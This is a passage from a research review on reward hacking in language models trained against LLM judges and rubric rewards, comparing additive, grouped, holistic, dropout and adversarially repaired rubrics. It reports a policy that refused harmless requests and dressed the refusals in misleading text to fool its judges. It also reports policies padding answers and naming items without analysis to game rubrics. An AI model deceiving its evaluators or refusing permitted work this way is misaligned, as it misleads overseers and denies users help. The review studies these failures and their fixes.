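Mahmoud and colleagues' and Liu and colleagues' results can't establish which kind of reward is hacked sooner. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel score slipped only slightly after its peak, but this doesn't show that additive rubrics are harder to hack, because the panel scored the rubric while Liu and colleagues' gold judge rated the whole answer. When Mahmoud and colleagues' judges rated whole answers, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini also finished well below the untrained model. The two studies also used different prompts and judges, and Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps, compared with fewer than 500 in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs.

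Policies trained with the reasoning judges received higher and higher ratings from the gold judge, improving rapidly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read one policy's answers, they found that it had learned to deceive both the reasoning judge and the gold judge. It refused harmless requests and surrounded the refusals with misleading text that made them look like the right response. All of the roughly 100 answers they inspected used this strategy. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn about it didn't help.

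The deception also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. With GPT-4.1 as judge, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. So when the training score and the gold score rise together, the policy may have found a way to fool both judges. The training judges had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, which may have given them the same weakness. With reasoning judges that hadn't learned to do this, the gold score fell as usual.

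Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found nearly the opposite for creative writing. Their judges chose the better of two stories. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on readers' votes for stories on Reddit, rated the policies by how often their stories won. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but judges that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons.

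In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. Policies trained with judges that answered immediately lost an average of 60 points after their peak, compared with 130 for those trained with reasoning judges, and some were still at their peak when the measurements ended. So training on an overall judgement doesn't always lead to a large decline within a few hundred steps.

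The two studies may disagree because of their gold judges. Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasoned before rating, and the judges that had learned its reasoning did best. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge answered immediately, and judges that also answered immediately did best. In each study, the judges that appeared to do best were the kind most like the gold judge. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility. When they asked a different model to compare stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred those from the immediate-answer runs in only 42 of 80 cases, about what chance would give.

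The gold judge also missed a fault that a human reader would spot quickly. At the peak of one highly rated run, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line.

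## The same criteria combined in different ways

Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free judges may have preferred the untrained model because the rubrics left out important faults, or because the additive formula let easy points offset serious failures. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tests the second explanation by changing only how the criteria are combined.

### Two scores for the same policy

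The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on medical prompts and rubrics from Li and colleagues' collection, with Doubao-mini as the judge. For the additive reward, the judge received the whole rubric in one call and returned yes or no for each criterion. For the rubric-guided holistic reward, as in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, it received the same list and returned one score from 1 to 10. Because the judge received all the criteria together in both cases, any difference between the two rewards can't come from judging criteria in separate calls.

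Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the policies' answers to HealthBench conversations on two measures. *Coverage* is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, the same kind used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. These include whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or asks for needed information.

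| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric (grouped and rewritten) | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Every trained policy in the table scored at least 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. Additive training lowered the score the most, by more than half. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of that loss, and asking for one holistic score recovered nearly 40%.

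Scores differ more between rewards than between repeat runs. On appropriateness, the three additive runs scored 24.3 to 28.4, the three grouped runs 31.9 to 38.8, and the three holistic runs 36.6 to 36.8. Qwen3-8B scored 62.5 before training. After training, it scored 29.5 with the additive reward, about 41 with the grouped criteria, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with the holistic score.

This is the most direct evidence so far that adding up separate verdicts does harm. The holistic judge also had the rubric, so the comparison doesn't show that rubrics themselves do harm. The researchers did not train a policy on a plain rating, which might have led to a smaller or larger loss of appropriateness.

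In a new set of runs with a checkpoint every 50 steps, most of the drop in the additive policy's appropriateness came by step 50, when it had fallen from 55.8 to 35.9. It ended at 23.8. ProRubric's was still 50.3 at step 50 but ended at 35.3, so its reward slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

The untrained model led on appropriateness, but its short, cautious answers left out much of what the physicians wanted. The researchers also asked two judges to compare pairs of whole answers without a rubric. Both judges preferred the untrained model to the additive policy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of the pairs with a clear winner and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. Against ProRubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in only 33% of such pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80%. The evidence that additive training made the answers worse is therefore fairly strong, but whether ProRubric made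 them better depends on the judge.

MedQA consists of medical exam questions with fixed answers, so it tests the models without a rubric. The untrained 4B model scored 65.2, the additive policy 62.6 and the ProRubric policy 65.1. At 8B, all three scored within a point of each other.

### Groups of criteria that must all hold

Adding up points gives the same reward to answers that reach the same total in different ways, as Yazdani and colleagues state formally. With the weights in the earlier fever example, an answer that meets every criterion except recommending urgent care (1.0) gets the same reward as one that meets every criterion except asking the baby's age (0.7) and recommending fluids (0.3).

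Grouping changes this by giving credit only for complete groups. Let qᵢ be 1 if an answer complies with criterion i and 0 otherwise. For a criterion that describes a fault, complying means avoiding the fault. Group k has the score

sₖ = the product of qᵢ over all criteria i in the group,

so one failure makes the whole group worth zero. The group's weight Wₖ is the sum of its criteria's weights, ignoring minus signs, and the reward is

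R = (W₁s₁ + W₂s₂ + … + W_K s_K) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K).

Suppose the first group in the fever rubric contains urgent care, the baby's age and avoiding the dangerous drug, with a total weight of 2.6. The second contains the warning signs, measuring temperature and fluids, with a total weight of 1.3. The short answer meets everything in the first group and nothing in the second, so it keeps its score of 2.6/3.9, or 0.67. The long answer gets no credit for the first group because it leaves out urgent care, so its score falls from 0.74 to 1.3/3.9, or 0.33, and it now ranks below the short answer.

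The result depends on grouping the criteria sensibly. If urgent care shared a group with temperature and fluids, and the other three criteria formed the second group, the short answer would fail both groups and score zero. The long answer would score 2.3/3.9, or 0.59, despite never recommending urgent care.

Grouping also changes what the policy gains by improving on one criterion. Under the additive formula, that gain is fixed. If the criteria in a group are met independently, raising the probability of meeting one of them by 0.1 instead adds

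0.1 × (the group's share of the total weight) × (the probability that the rest of the group holds).

Suppose the policy asks the baby's age in 90% of its answers, avoids the dangerous drug in 90%, lists the warning signs in 50% and explains how to measure temperature in 20%. Raising the probability of urgent-care advice by 0.1 would add 0.054 to the expected reward, compared with 0.026 under the additive formula. The same increase for advice on fluids would add 0.003 instead of 0.008. Improving urgent-care advice would therefore add 16 times as much reward as improving advice on fluids, up from about three times under the additive formula.

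But the individual weights inside a group no longer matter, and a trivial criterion becomes valuable when it is the last one missing from its group. If the policy already listed the warning signs and explained temperature in 90% of its answers, an extra 0.1 on fluids would add 0.027, slightly more than urgent care did under the additive formula.

The formula describes the intended rule more accurately than it describes the training procedure. In training, the judge was told to pass a group only if every item held, and it gave one verdict for the whole group. Because no program multiplied separate verdicts, a lenient judge could still pass a group with one item unmet.

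### Failure clauses

Before training, ProRubric uses a model to sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, and to rewrite each group as a short paragraph instead of keeping the original text. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the answer fail the group regardless of what else it contains. These clauses can cover faults that no original criterion mentioned.

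One training prompt comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned its 32 criteria into four groups:

| Group | Weight | Examples of what makes an answer fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 | Presenting the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | Giving only harmless explanations, or one definite diagnosis |
| Expected examination and tests | 36 | Leaving out CT imaging of both areas |
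| Clear communication | 20 | Using unexplained jargon |

The reward still adds up the groups' points, so an answer that fails to recognise the emergency can score 174/233, or 0.75, by satisfying the other three groups. An answer also fails the emergency group if it leaves out advice not to eat or drink, so a reply that sends the person straight to hospital could lose as many points as one that tells them to rest at home. Grouping makes both good and questionable criteria harder to ignore.

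The failure clauses made a modest difference. Removing most of them lowered ProRubric's appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5 and left its coverage almost unchanged. Strict yes/no grading wasn't essential, since a version that rated each group from 0 to 3 scored 36.3 on appropriateness and 35.1 on coverage.

Putting all the criteria into one group gave the same appropriateness (36.9) but lower coverage (33.5). In about two-thirds of GRPO's groups of answers, every answer then got the same reward, which left the policy with less to learn from. The rewards that did better than the additive one have little in common except that none of them adds up separate scores for each criterion.

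*RUBAS* (2026) uses a rule similar to a failure clause to train agents (models that act through software tools). If an agent breaks a non-negotiable criterion, it receives a penalty score for that whole dimension of its behaviour. *RUBAS* then takes a weighted average of the dimension scores, so good scores on other dimensions can still offset the penalty.

### Incentives visible before training

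The researchers also measured how each of the other rewards responded to the edits they had made to the untrained model's answers.

| Edit | Additive | Grouped word for word | One holistic score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
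| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Only the additive reward clearly increased when an answer named another item. The other three changes in that row are small enough to be due to chance.

No criterion prohibited the needless test, but the holistic judge lowered its overall score by 4.5 points, almost as much as ProRubric did with its failure clauses. This supports the theoretical argument that a holistic judge can penalise a fault missing from the list.

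None of the rewards strongly penalises deleting the most important advice. Deleting it lowered the score by 2.2 points under ProRubric and by about 1 point under the others, little more than a harmless paraphrase did. This may be one reason appropriateness fell under every reward.

### Length, drift, weights and judges

The additive policy's answers were almost four times as long as the untrained model's, so length is an obvious possible explanation. The researchers tested it and several others with further runs.

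| Training run | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Additive, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Additive, more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Additive, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Additive, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty of 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
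| ProRubric, KL penalty of 0.04 | 53.6 | 28.4 | 3,300 |

Length can't explain most of the difference between the holistic and additive rewards. Halving the response limit made the answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, and the holistic policy scored 10.7 points higher than the additive policy with answers only about 1,000 characters shorter. Length may still explain part of the drop from the untrained model's score, because even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's answers. Every run in the table that scored above 45 averaged under 5,000 characters.

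A strong KL penalty restored most of the additive policy's appropriateness but left little of its gain in coverage. ProRubric with a penalty of 0.01 was a better compromise, keeping nearly half of its gain in coverage and losing 6.1 points of appropriateness, compared with 17.3 without a penalty. At the strongest penalty, ProRubric led the additive reward by 4.3 points, short of the 5-point minimum the researchers had set in advance for that test.

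Tripling the weight of critical criteria, giving no weight to formatting and duplicates, and penalising needless tests made no improvement. This is useful for developers to know because adjusting weights is the easiest fix to try. GRPO's rescaling may have cancelled some of the change.

Additive training lowered appropriateness scores under all three evaluating judges, but estimates of the loss range from 8 to 28 points. GPT-5.6-luna ranked 11 of the models in a similar order to DeepSeek-V4-Pro (rank correlation 0.84) but gave much lower scores. For appropriateness, it gave the untrained model 33.7, the additive policy 14.4, and the grouped, holistic and ProRubric policies between 20 and 23. Doubao-lite, which is related to the training judge, gave higher scores, with 78.0 for the untrained model, 69.8 for the additive policy and 77.8 for the holistic one.

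The additive policies also seem to have learned to satisfy models from the training judge's family. In the untrained model's answers, about 28% of the physicians' positive criteria were accepted by Doubao-lite but rejected by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the additive policies' answers, the share was 44% to 46%. A stronger training judge might narrow the gap between additive and holistic rewards, since using one reduced the loss of quality in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, but none of the controls tested this.

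DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another, scoring 0.62 on HealthBench's agreement test against 0.65 for the average physician. It did worst on criteria about how complex an answer should be, scoring 0.45 against 0.57. That is a weakness here because one of the main complaints about the trained policies is that they wrote too much. No physicians compared the policies' answers.

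In another run, the researchers used the rubrics without reinforcement learning, training the model to imitate a published set of answers, each the best of six by rubric score. This model scored 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model, and about the same as ProRubric on the full HealthBench, but its scores on MedQA and GPQA-Diamond each fell by more than 5 points. Choosing the best of six answers puts much less optimisation pressure on a rubric than 300 steps of training against it, so a rubric that is safe for selecting data may still be a poor reward.

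### Adding the missing criterion

If missing criteria cause some of the harm, adding them should help even when the formula stays additive. The researchers gave every rubric an extra criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This criterion made up between a sixth and a third of the new total weight.

| Reward | Appropriateness without the criterion | With it |
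|---|---|---|
| Additive | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

The extra criterion improved the additive policy by 8.2 points, about as much as grouping the original criteria did (8.9). Coverage didn't fall. This supports both explanations of the harm, since changing the formula and filling a gap in the rubric each helped. Doing both helped more than either alone, but still left the policies about 10 points below the untrained model.

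The comparison somewhat favours the extra criterion, because it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' consensus criteria. There was a similar overlap when Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the consensus subset of HealthBench, using 13 general criteria based on the benchmark's own rubrics. The model's score on held-out conversations from that subset rose by 25.4%. Even their baseline, which used a fixed rubric throughout training, rose by 7.5%. A policy can evidently improve on this kind of criterion when the reward includes it.

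### Why medicine suffered most

The researchers repeated the experiment in science, dialogue and writing. Physicians' criteria don't apply there, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro used four general criteria in all four subjects. An answer had to deal with the main request first, suit the user's situation, include only helpful material, without repetition, and distinguish supported claims from uncertain ones.

| Subject | Untrained score | Change with additive reward | Change with ProRubric |
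|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Medical rubrics are easy to satisfy with brief mentions. Naming an item without analysing it raised the additive reward by 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue and 1.3 in writing, and lowered it by 0.8 in science. Science criteria typically require a derivation, which the policy can't supply just by using the right term.

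Adding correct but unrequested material also raised the reward in every subject, by between 10.8 and 22.7 points. This could explain why science answers became less focused even though naming terms didn't raise the reward. It doesn't explain the result for writing, where added material raised the reward by 18.9 points but training improved the answers. The researchers suggest that a writing policy may work new material into the text instead of attaching it at the end, but they haven't established this. Science also had 7.5 criteria per question, compared with about 30 in the other subjects, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of its rubrics.

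Changing only the formula helped less in science than in medicine and dialogue. Grouping the original criteria, asking for one holistic score, or rewriting each criterion separately recovered at most 3.2 points of the 11.2-point loss. ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, but it also rewrites the groups and adds failure clauses. So the additive formula seems to explain much of the harm in medicine and dialogue, but only a small part in science.

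The science results also varied greatly with the judge. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the additive policy to the untrained model in 262 of 300 pairs. GPT-5.6-luna judged the same pairs and preferred the additive policy in 15, the untrained model in 151, and neither in the rest. Apparently DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave more weight to the additive policy's extra completeness, and GPT-5.6-luna to its extra length.

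ProRubric's approach does worse than the additive policy when users want an exhaustive answer. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of the scientific literature, it scored 61.1, while the additive policy scored 62.9.

### Credit that depends on another criterion

Some criteria make sense only if an answer meets another one first. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a potassium level of 3.9. One criterion asks the answer to explain that this level is normal, and another asks it to conclude that low potassium probably isn't causing the symptoms. An additive reward gives full credit for the conclusion even if the answer gets the potassium level wrong.

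Their method, GEAR, reduces the credit for a criterion when its prerequisite looks doubtful, instead of removing it completely. Before training, a model marks which criteria depend on which others. If a criterion has one prerequisite, its adjusted score is

p × [q + (1 − q)λ],

where p is the judge's score for the criterion, q is the adjusted score for its prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for a weak dependency and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 when the first criterion determines whether the second applies at all, as when a penalty for recommending an unsafe drug applies only to pregnant patients. If the judge gives the conclusion about potassium 0.9 but the explanation only 0.1, a strong dependency reduces the credit for the conclusion to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 0.25.

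The experiment compared two policies trained with the same prompts, rubrics and judge. Only the reward's treatment of dependencies between criteria differed. Each score is an average over three runs and over medical, writing and legal tests.

| Treatment of dependencies | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored (additive) | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| No credit without the prerequisite | 64.0 | 64.1 |
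| Prerequisites written into the criteria, then added up | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Credit reduced (GEAR) | 72.6 | 73.9 |

GEAR improved on the additive reward by about 6 to 7 points. Giving the model random dependencies instead of real ones slightly lowered its HealthBench score, so the benefit doesn't come from reducing credit indiscriminately. Writing the prerequisites into the criteria produced about half the improvement without changing the formula.

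The all-or-nothing rule did worse than simple addition, which suggests that conjunctive grouping is risky. When the judge wrongly rejects a prerequisite, the policy also loses credit for everything that depends on it. On human-labelled cases, the all-or-nothing rule kept only 23% of the credit answers deserved for dependent criteria, compared with 65% for GEAR. The judge was Qwen3-8B, and all-or-nothing rules should do less damage with a more accurate judge.

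Almost all of these tests use rubric scores, so they can't show whether GEAR prevents the loss of appropriateness found in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The best evidence that GEAR improves more than rubric scores is a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, in which people preferred GEAR's answer in 73% of the cases without a tie. However, they judged how well the answers seemed to fit the rubric, not whether a medical or legal expert would approve of them.

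### When nobody trains on the score

Changing the formula for combining criteria makes much less difference when the answers are fixed. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts the same and compared several ways of combining them, including weighting criteria by importance, giving overlapping criteria less weight, and building up scores through a hierarchy. None gave a consistent improvement, and the paper concludes that the design of the criteria matters more than how they are combined.

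Some formulas rank fixed answers better than others. Fan and colleagues capped each criterion's influence, resetting the cap for each group from the judge's typical high and low scores. Of the methods they compared, this one ranked answers most accurately, and the policy trained on it also scored highest on WritingBench. But ranking accuracy here means only fidelity to the rubric, which may not be the same as quality.

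These results are compatible with the large effects in training. An ordinary answer that meets the important criteria usually meets many of the minor ones too, so most formulas rank answers the same way. A policy trained on an additive score can learn to write the exceptions, such as the very long reply about a baby's fever that failed both of the physicians' criteria. The ProRubric policy answered the same message in 5,277 characters, about half the length, and met both criteria.

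## Repairs tested in training

In the experiments above, stronger training judges and grouped criteria with failure clauses limited the damage from hacking, and developers report suppressing particular tricks by adding criteria against them. Researchers have also tried changing the rubric during training, attacking it before training, and removing the judge altogether. Each repair is based on an assumption about why hacking happens, so its results are evidence about the cause. That evidence is weaker if the repair could have helped for another reason, such as keeping answers short.

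### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same things at every step, so a shortcut that satisfies a criterion keeps earning points. *Rubric Dropout*, from August 2026, tests a method that removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. If mⱼ is 1 when criterion j stays and 0 when it goes, the reward is

r = (m₁w₁c₁ + … + mₖwₖcₖ) / (m₁w₁ + … + mₖwₖ).

The mask always keeps at least three criteria. All answers to a prompt share one mask (one set of m values) because GRPO compares them with each other, and the comparison would mean little if one answer were scored on the urgent care criterion and another on the fluids criterion. Sharing the mask also gives every answer in the group the same denominator, which GRPO's rescaling cancels.

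In the earlier fever example, the long answer without urgent-care advice always outscores the short one on the full rubric. There are 20 ways to drop three of the six criteria. The long answer scores higher in 10 of them, the short one in 8, and they tie in 2. Dropout therefore makes the preference for the worse answer much less consistent, but doesn't reverse it.

The researchers trained Qwen3 policies on medical and science rubrics from Li and colleagues' collection, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to prompts from HealthBench-Hard or ResearchQA. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while its GPT-4o-mini score rose to 72%. In science, the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600, a much steeper decline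 than Mahmoud and colleagues found.

The table gives average gold scores over steps 400 to 600, when most of the policies were past their peak.

| Policy size | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

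Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With 50% dropout, the 8B science policy lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In medicine, the peaks barely changed (31.2 and 31.5), so dropout would help little there if a developer could stop training at the peak. Finding the peak requires a gold judge, though, and the one in this study cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

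Slower learning doesn't seem to explain the benefit of dropout. On the training prompts, the 8B medical policies reached nearly the same full-rubric score with 50% dropout (97.6) as without it (98.0). At the points where GPT-4o-mini was wrongly crediting 40% of the criteria in each run, the gold score was 31.3 with dropout and 28.5 without it. The advantage persisted when the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data.

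However, nearly every result comes from a single run. A second run of the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, no better than the run without dropout. The 1.9-point gain for the 8B medical policy could therefore be luck. The science gains are larger, and dropout did better in 11 of the table's 12 comparisons and tied in the other.

The science policy trained without dropout eventually reached the length limit on every answer, padding its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists. Some of its decline may therefore be due to excessive length. Dropout helped most on criteria that require real content. At step 600, with 50% dropout, the gold judge accepted 55.9% of the criteria about comparisons, versus 41.9% without dropout. For criteria that require examples, the figures were 63.4% and 59.5%.

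### Why dropout might help

Dropout doesn't change what the reward favours on average. If each criterion has an independent chance f of removal, an answer's lead over its group's average, before GRPO's rescaling, shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − f. The removal also adds noise with variance

f(1 − f)(w₁²d₁² + … + wₖ²dₖ²),

where dⱼ is the difference between the answer's verdict on criterion j and the group's average verdict. An answer that leads because of one 10-point criterion has ten times the variance of an answer with an equal lead spread over ten 1-point criteria. Training should therefore make slower progress towards tricks that exploit a single criterion than towards broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

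The argument applies less well to tricks that work on many criteria at once, such as the false claims of compliance in *OPD Before RL*. Dropout also can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

Near-duplicate criteria also weaken dropout. One medical rubric on nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in toddlers, has three criteria about the age after which it becomes rare. With 50% dropout, all three disappear only about one time in eight, so the policy usually still earns some reward for stating that age. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole.

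At 8B, block dropout scored 0.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in medicine and 1.5 points higher in science. It also reduced false credit. The largest reported gain, 2.8 points for the 4B medical policy, depends on which runs are compared. It comes from a block dropout run that scored 25.9 and an ordinary dropout run that scored 23.1, but a second run of each scored 25.1 and 26.2, which favours ordinary dropout. These differences are small, although overlapping criteria may well contribute to hacking. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found no benefit from giving duplicate criteria no weight.

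### Giving more weight to informative criteria

Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, took nearly the opposite approach. Their method, POW3R, gives extra weight to criteria on which the current group's answers differ, because GRPO can learn only from those criteria. It changes the weights only in the training reward, so evaluation still uses the weights people assigned.

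Tyagi and colleagues report that POW3R beat ordinary GRPO in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same plateau in a quarter to two-fifths of the steps. They measured the average rubric score and the share of answers that met every required criterion. Yazdani and colleagues also found a small advantage, averaging 0.9 points, when they compared policies by the criteria each policy met.

In *Rubric Dropout*, POW3R scored lower than ordinary GRPO under the gold judge late in training on HealthBench-Hard (27.0 compared with 28.2), and GPT-4o-mini gave it more false credit than any other policy in that comparison. Its best checkpoint reached 31.0, almost the same as ordinary GRPO's, so the difference came from a faster decline. *Rubric Dropout* recalculated the weights at every step, whereas the original method smooths them over time, and it had no category labels to balance the criteria, so the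 original version might do better.

These results are compatible, because faster learning of a rubric can also mean faster learning of its loopholes. When a policy has partly learned a trick, only some answers in each group use it. Verdicts on the criterion that rewards the trick then vary widely, so POW3R gives that criterion more weight.

The best version of Yazdani and colleagues' own item-response-theory reward scored 1.7 points higher on average than ordinary GRPO. Its median answer was also shorter in all 12 combinations of dataset and policy. This suggests that adaptive weighting doesn't always encourage padding, but they measured whether answers met the criteria, not the gap between training and gold scores.

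### Attacking the rubric before training

RubricArmor (Yang and colleagues, October 2026) treats gaps and vague wording in the rubric as the problem, and tries to find them before any policy can exploit them. In one simple example, the question is what the capital of France is. A rubric that checks only for Paris gives full marks to an answer that places Paris in Asia.

After a model writes a first rubric, RubricArmor repeats this loop:

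1. An attacker model writes an answer that should pass every criterion but seriously fail the task, and describes the failure.
2. The grading model checks that the answer really gets full marks.
3. A quality judge that hasn't seen the rubric decides whether the described failure is present and serious.
4. If it is, a repair model rewrites the rubric to catch it.
5. The system keeps the new rubric only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

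The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change. GPT-4.1-mini was the grader, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was used for every other role.

These repaired rubrics reached the 77.1% accuracy on paired answers reported earlier, up from 70.1% for the first drafts. The gain came from better criteria rather than a longer list, since the rubrics hardly grew. On JudgeBench, for example, the average rose from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria.

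The ablation shows why the attacker needs to write a deliberately flawed answer. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote an answer that passed the rubric but had no deliberate fault. Imagined faults may lead to criteria that penalise good answers, and an ordinary passing answer reveals little about what the rubric misses.

The benefit also depends on the model that writes the rubrics. On JudgeBench, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1, whose first-draft rubrics were already much better.

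Yang and colleagues then trained three small policies on 2,000 real user requests, using rubrics from five methods. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. In the other two, *Chasing the Tail*'s rubrics led by less than half a point, and that lead disappeared after correction for length or style. RubricArmor's policies also had the highest average scores on HealthBench-Hard, although they were trained on general requests.

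Better rubrics therefore seem to produce modestly better policies. For Qwen3-4B, the length-corrected AlpacaEval score was 42.4 with RubricArmor, 41.7 with the first-draft rubrics and 40.0 before training. Yang and colleagues didn't track the training score against a gold score, so it's unclear whether the policies hacked their rewards less. They describe their evidence on hacking as indirect.

### Writing new criteria during training

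An attacker model may not find the tricks that a policy will discover. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) instead adds criteria as the policy's answers change. At each step, o3-mini compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version and lists meaningful differences that the rubric doesn't cover. It then turns these differences into weighted criteria and merges duplicates, which adds about eight criteria per prompt.

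Suppose a rubric on testing for carbon dioxide gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer gets those points even if it adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Comparing two answers can reveal such irrelevant remarks, as well as useful points the rubric doesn't cover.

Rezaei and colleagues prove a simple bound to justify this. If true quality is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, the error in the training gradient is at most

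√E‖∇ log π‖² × (total absolute weight of the missing criteria),

where ∇ log π is the direction that makes an answer more likely. Adding the right criteria lowers this limit. The proof doesn't show that o3-mini will find the right ones, and a quality that depends on how criteria interact doesn't fit the assumption.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several rewards, including an overall rating from o3-mini. GPT-4.1-mini graded the rubrics. The GPQA-Diamond scores come from separate policies trained on expert science and maths prompts.

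| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Overall rating | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 34.5 |
| Rubric by o3-mini | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 36.6 |
| Rubric by people | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Human rubric and universal requirement | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Human rubric and new criteria (comparison with starting policy) | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
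| Human rubric and new criteria (comparison with previous step) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

The human rubrics beat the overall rating on all four measures, but the rubrics that o3-mini wrote did so on only three, mostly by small margins. So part of the human rubrics' advantage probably comes from what people put in them. Neither the overall rating nor the human rubrics raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval score above the starting model's, which suggests that both mainly made the policy's responses longer.

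Adding criteria during training raised the length-corrected score by 2.4 to 3.5 points over the human rubrics alone. Some of the new criteria penalised excessive detail and long lists. Viswanathan and colleagues' fixed universal requirement raised the score by 2.3 points with almost no extra resources, so much of the benefit may come from telling the judge to penalise clutter. The new criteria had a clearer advantage on Arena-Hard and GPQA-Diamond.

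### Criteria grounded in search results

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used changing rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes reports with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 wrote criteria for most prompts from search results. During training, it also read each group of answers and wrote new criteria for useful findings or bad habits. One bad habit, which a negative criterion can penalise, was copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look more precise.

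The initial criteria stay throughout. Among the added ones, the system deletes any criterion on which all the answers score the same, ranks the rest by how much their scores vary, and keeps a fixed number from the top. POW3R also favours informative criteria, but here GPT-4.1 can add a penalty when it detects a trick.

Removing the changing criteria lowered average performance by up to 2 points, and the gap grew as training continued. A separate 500-step test compared sources for the initial criteria. The average score over four benchmarks was 54.7 before training, 54.8 after training with a general rubric, 55.6 with rubrics written without search and 56.7 with search-based rubrics. Search can add criteria that check facts the rubric-writing model couldn't supply on its own.

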